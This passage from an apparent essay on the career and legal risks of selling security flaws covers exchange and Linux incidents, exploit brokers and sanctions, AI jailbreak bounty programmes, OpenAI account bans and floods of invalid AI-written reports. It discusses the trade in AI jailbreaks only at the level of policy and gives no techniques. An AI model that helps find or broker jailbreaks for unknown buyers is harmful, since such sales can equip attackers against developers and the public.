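The dispute between the blockchain security firm CertiK and the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken is closer to ordinary research. In June 2024, CertiK found a flaw that let a user credit an account with money that had never arrived. According to Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, someone first demonstrated this with $4, which would have been enough to earn a bounty. Nearly $3 million was then withdrawn through accounts linked to the researchers. Percoco said they refused to return the money until Kraken estimated how much damage the flaw could have caused, and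 he called this extortion.

CertiK said it had been testing whether large withdrawals would set off Kraken's alarms and had always intended to return the money. It accused Kraken of threatening its employees. A day after the dispute became public, Kraken confirmed that CertiK had returned the funds, minus fees. No charges appear to have followed.

CertiK found a serious flaw in Kraken, which had a bounty programme, but many people remember the case for the $3 million that CertiK's researchers withdrew. They could have avoided most of the dispute by stopping after their initial $4 test. It is harder to say whether CertiK suffered lasting damage, because nobody outside the company knows how many clients it lost, if any.

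The University of Minnesota's Linux study involved no payment, but it damaged the standing of people who had nothing to do with it. In April 2021, maintainers banned the entire university from contributing after a student in the same research group sent in faulty code changes, which the maintainers took for another experiment. Volunteers then reviewed more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions and found most of them sound.

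In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defense contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he took eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. His employer lost $35 million. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* identifies the broker as Operation Zero.

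Williams went to prison for selling his employer's property, so his sentence doesn't show how risky it is to sell one's own research. The US sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, are more relevant to independent researchers. The Treasury imposed them in February 2026, on the day Williams was sentenced, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* describes them as the first enforcement under a US law on stolen intellectual property.

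Americans generally can't do business with a sanctioned company, even to sell their own work. A government can sanction a broker after the researcher has signed a contract. That could be a serious problem for a researcher still waiting for installments or for support payments like those Williams had agreed with his buyer.

The Uber, Kraken and Williams cases became public because someone had done something alarming, and the Minnesota case because maintainers felt deceived. They show what can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often careful sellers get into trouble.

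### What is known about AI researchers

There appears to be no public case of a developer, employer or access programme rejecting someone for selling a jailbreak to a third party. The closest evidence is a few warnings and account bans.

In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of its new o1 models that they could lose access. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* reports that Marco Figueroa, who ran Mozilla's AI bounty programme, 0DIN, was among them. Running a well-known programme evidently did not exempt him from the rules. There is no sign that the warning harmed his career, and 0DIN still accepts reports on OpenAI's models.

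In October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a researcher known as log4j, two days after they had posted about taking control of their own Samsung television. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* reports that OpenAI's email cited only "Cyber Abuse". The researcher claimed to have lost about $500 and said they had never used OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not confirmed what triggered the ban. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that an OpenAI engineer said such blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing the problem.

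A doctoral student who studies language model security describes a similar experience in *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The student lost access to more than two years of work after an automated flag for "Cyber Abuse". OpenAI's staff reportedly wrote that the warning was a mistake, but the account stayed locked. A support representative then promised to investigate. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the student's story.

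Neither log4j nor the student had sold anything, so their experiences don't show how developers treat sellers. They do suggest that a ban is poor evidence of bad conduct, so employers should be careful about relying on one. The financial loss can also be significant, since the $500 that log4j reported losing is as much as 0DIN pays for many jailbreaks.

The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because researchers under confidentiality contracts may be unable to explain what happened to them, and rejected applicants rarely learn the reason. A survey comparing people who have sold AI flaws with people who reported them directly would be much more informative than more anecdotes.

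### The case for working outside official programmes

Public jailbreaking has helped some people's careers. LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, a Greek article based on a Guardian report, profiles Valen Tagliabue, who studied psychology and cognitive science. He has done well in jailbreak contests and worked with AI labs. When he breaks a model, he tells the developer privately. The work can also be distressing, and he described crying the day after he spent hours manipulating a chatbot.

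Pliny the Liberator publishes far more openly, and Time magazine included Pliny in its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Most people who post jailbreaks online probably get neither fame nor a job, but these two researchers' careers show that developers' disapproval of public jailbreaking doesn't always lead to exclusion.

0DIN can help a lesser-known researcher build a record. It publishes leaderboards that rank contributors by the number and quality of their submissions. The most prolific contributor on one version of the list had 43. For an unaffiliated researcher, public credit from Mozilla might be worth more than the bounty.

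Researchers may also have no official bounty programme to turn to. OpenAI's and Google's public bounties exclude jailbreaks, so a third party may be the only buyer. Ordinary security programmes can close too. Mozilla has announced a pause in its *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* from September 11, 2026 until early 2027, although it still accepts critical reports.

A researcher who sells a flaw has a strong defence if she tried to reach the developer first, kept a record of her attempts and chose a buyer that notifies developers. A closed bounty programme is a much weaker excuse for selling to someone whose intentions she doesn't know, because she could still report the flaw without payment or go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

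### Invalid AI-written reports

Honest researchers can also lose trust because of other people's reports. On October 1, 2026, Google paused vulnerability submissions for products covered by its open-source software bounty. It blamed a "significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The pause does not affect reports already in progress or those about supply chain problems, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

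The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, went further and ended their bounty in January 2026. In May 2025, their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had announced that the team would instantly ban anyone who submitted what it considered "AI slop". He said the project had not seen a single valid report made with AI help (Willison, 2025). Later that year, he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find many real problems in curl. The quality of a report therefore depends heavily on who checks it, and a team that rejects all AI-assisted reports will miss real flaws.

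Other projects have started to screen researchers by their past submissions before considering their reports. The team behind Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between December 15 and January 15 and could not keep up. The team's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* set a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a researcher's past submissions. Newcomers could at first send a limited number of reports, but since February 19, 2026, they have had to contact the team through Slack instead.

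A rough calculation shows why this is tempting. The numbers are invented, and each report takes two hours to check.

| Source of reports | Reports a month | Valid reports | Hours of checking per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known researchers | 10 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Unknown researchers | 90 | 9 | 20 |
| Unknown researchers, after invalid reports triple | 252 | 9 | 56 |

The unknown researchers find just as many real flaws after the increase, but the team has to do almost three times as much work to identify each one. If the team stops reading their reports, it saves 504 hours a month but misses nine of the 17 valid findings.

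This can particularly hurt people who have worked for brokers. A researcher might have sold excellent exploits for years, but none of those sales would count towards her HackerOne score. When she first reports something openly, the recipient may not be able to tell her from someone who pasted a chatbot's answer into a form.

Researchers who use AI tools can protect themselves by reproducing every finding and reading the programme's rules. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires a human expert to confirm any vulnerability found by an automated "hackbot" before submission, and makes the operator responsible for the tool's behavior. HackerOne says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that it has updated the code for AI-assisted research but still expects high-quality, valid reports.

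pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, describes the penalties for misuse as a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban. The audit bears a date five days earlier than the rule change it describes, so researchers should check HackerOne's current code before relying on those details.

The audit also classified the automation rules of 590 HackerOne programmes by searching for relevant terms. Of these, 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or limited them, 259 did not mention them and only two explicitly allowed them. A keyword search will misclassify some policies, but researchers who use AI cannot assume that a programme allows automated testing.

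### Questions to ask before joining a programme

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by getting written answers before she tests anything or hands over a finding.

- **Who owns the system, and has that company approved the test?** If the owner has not given permission, the researcher should check its terms and decide whether she can afford to lose her account.
- **When will the developer learn about the flaw?** The contract should give a date and let the researcher notify the developer herself if the buyer fails to do so. She should also ask what happens if the buyer rejects the report.
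- **Who will receive the finding, and how will they use it?** If the buyer refuses to describe its customers, the researcher cannot judge whether the sale will help defenders or attackers. She should not sell a working jailbreak for CBRN weapons to such a buyer at any price.
- **Is the sale legal?** This includes export rules and sanctions, which can change while payments are outstanding. For a large sale, a lawyer's fee is probably worth paying.
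- **Does anyone else have rights to the work?** An employer or university may own research done with its equipment or during working hours, and a previous NDA may cover the same technique.
- **What can the researcher say afterwards?** She should at least try to keep the right to name the programme, describe the general type of flaw and say when she found it. An unlimited ban on discussing the work should raise the price considerably, or end the negotiation.
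- **Who will know her identity?** 0DIN lets researchers stay anonymous in public but requires government photo identification before it pays them. Other buyers may share a researcher's name with customers unless the contract forbids it.
- **What evidence of good faith can she keep?** Dated messages, test logs without dangerous outputs, and proof that she contacted the developer could all help if someone later questions her conduct. She should check that the contract doesn't require her to destroy them.
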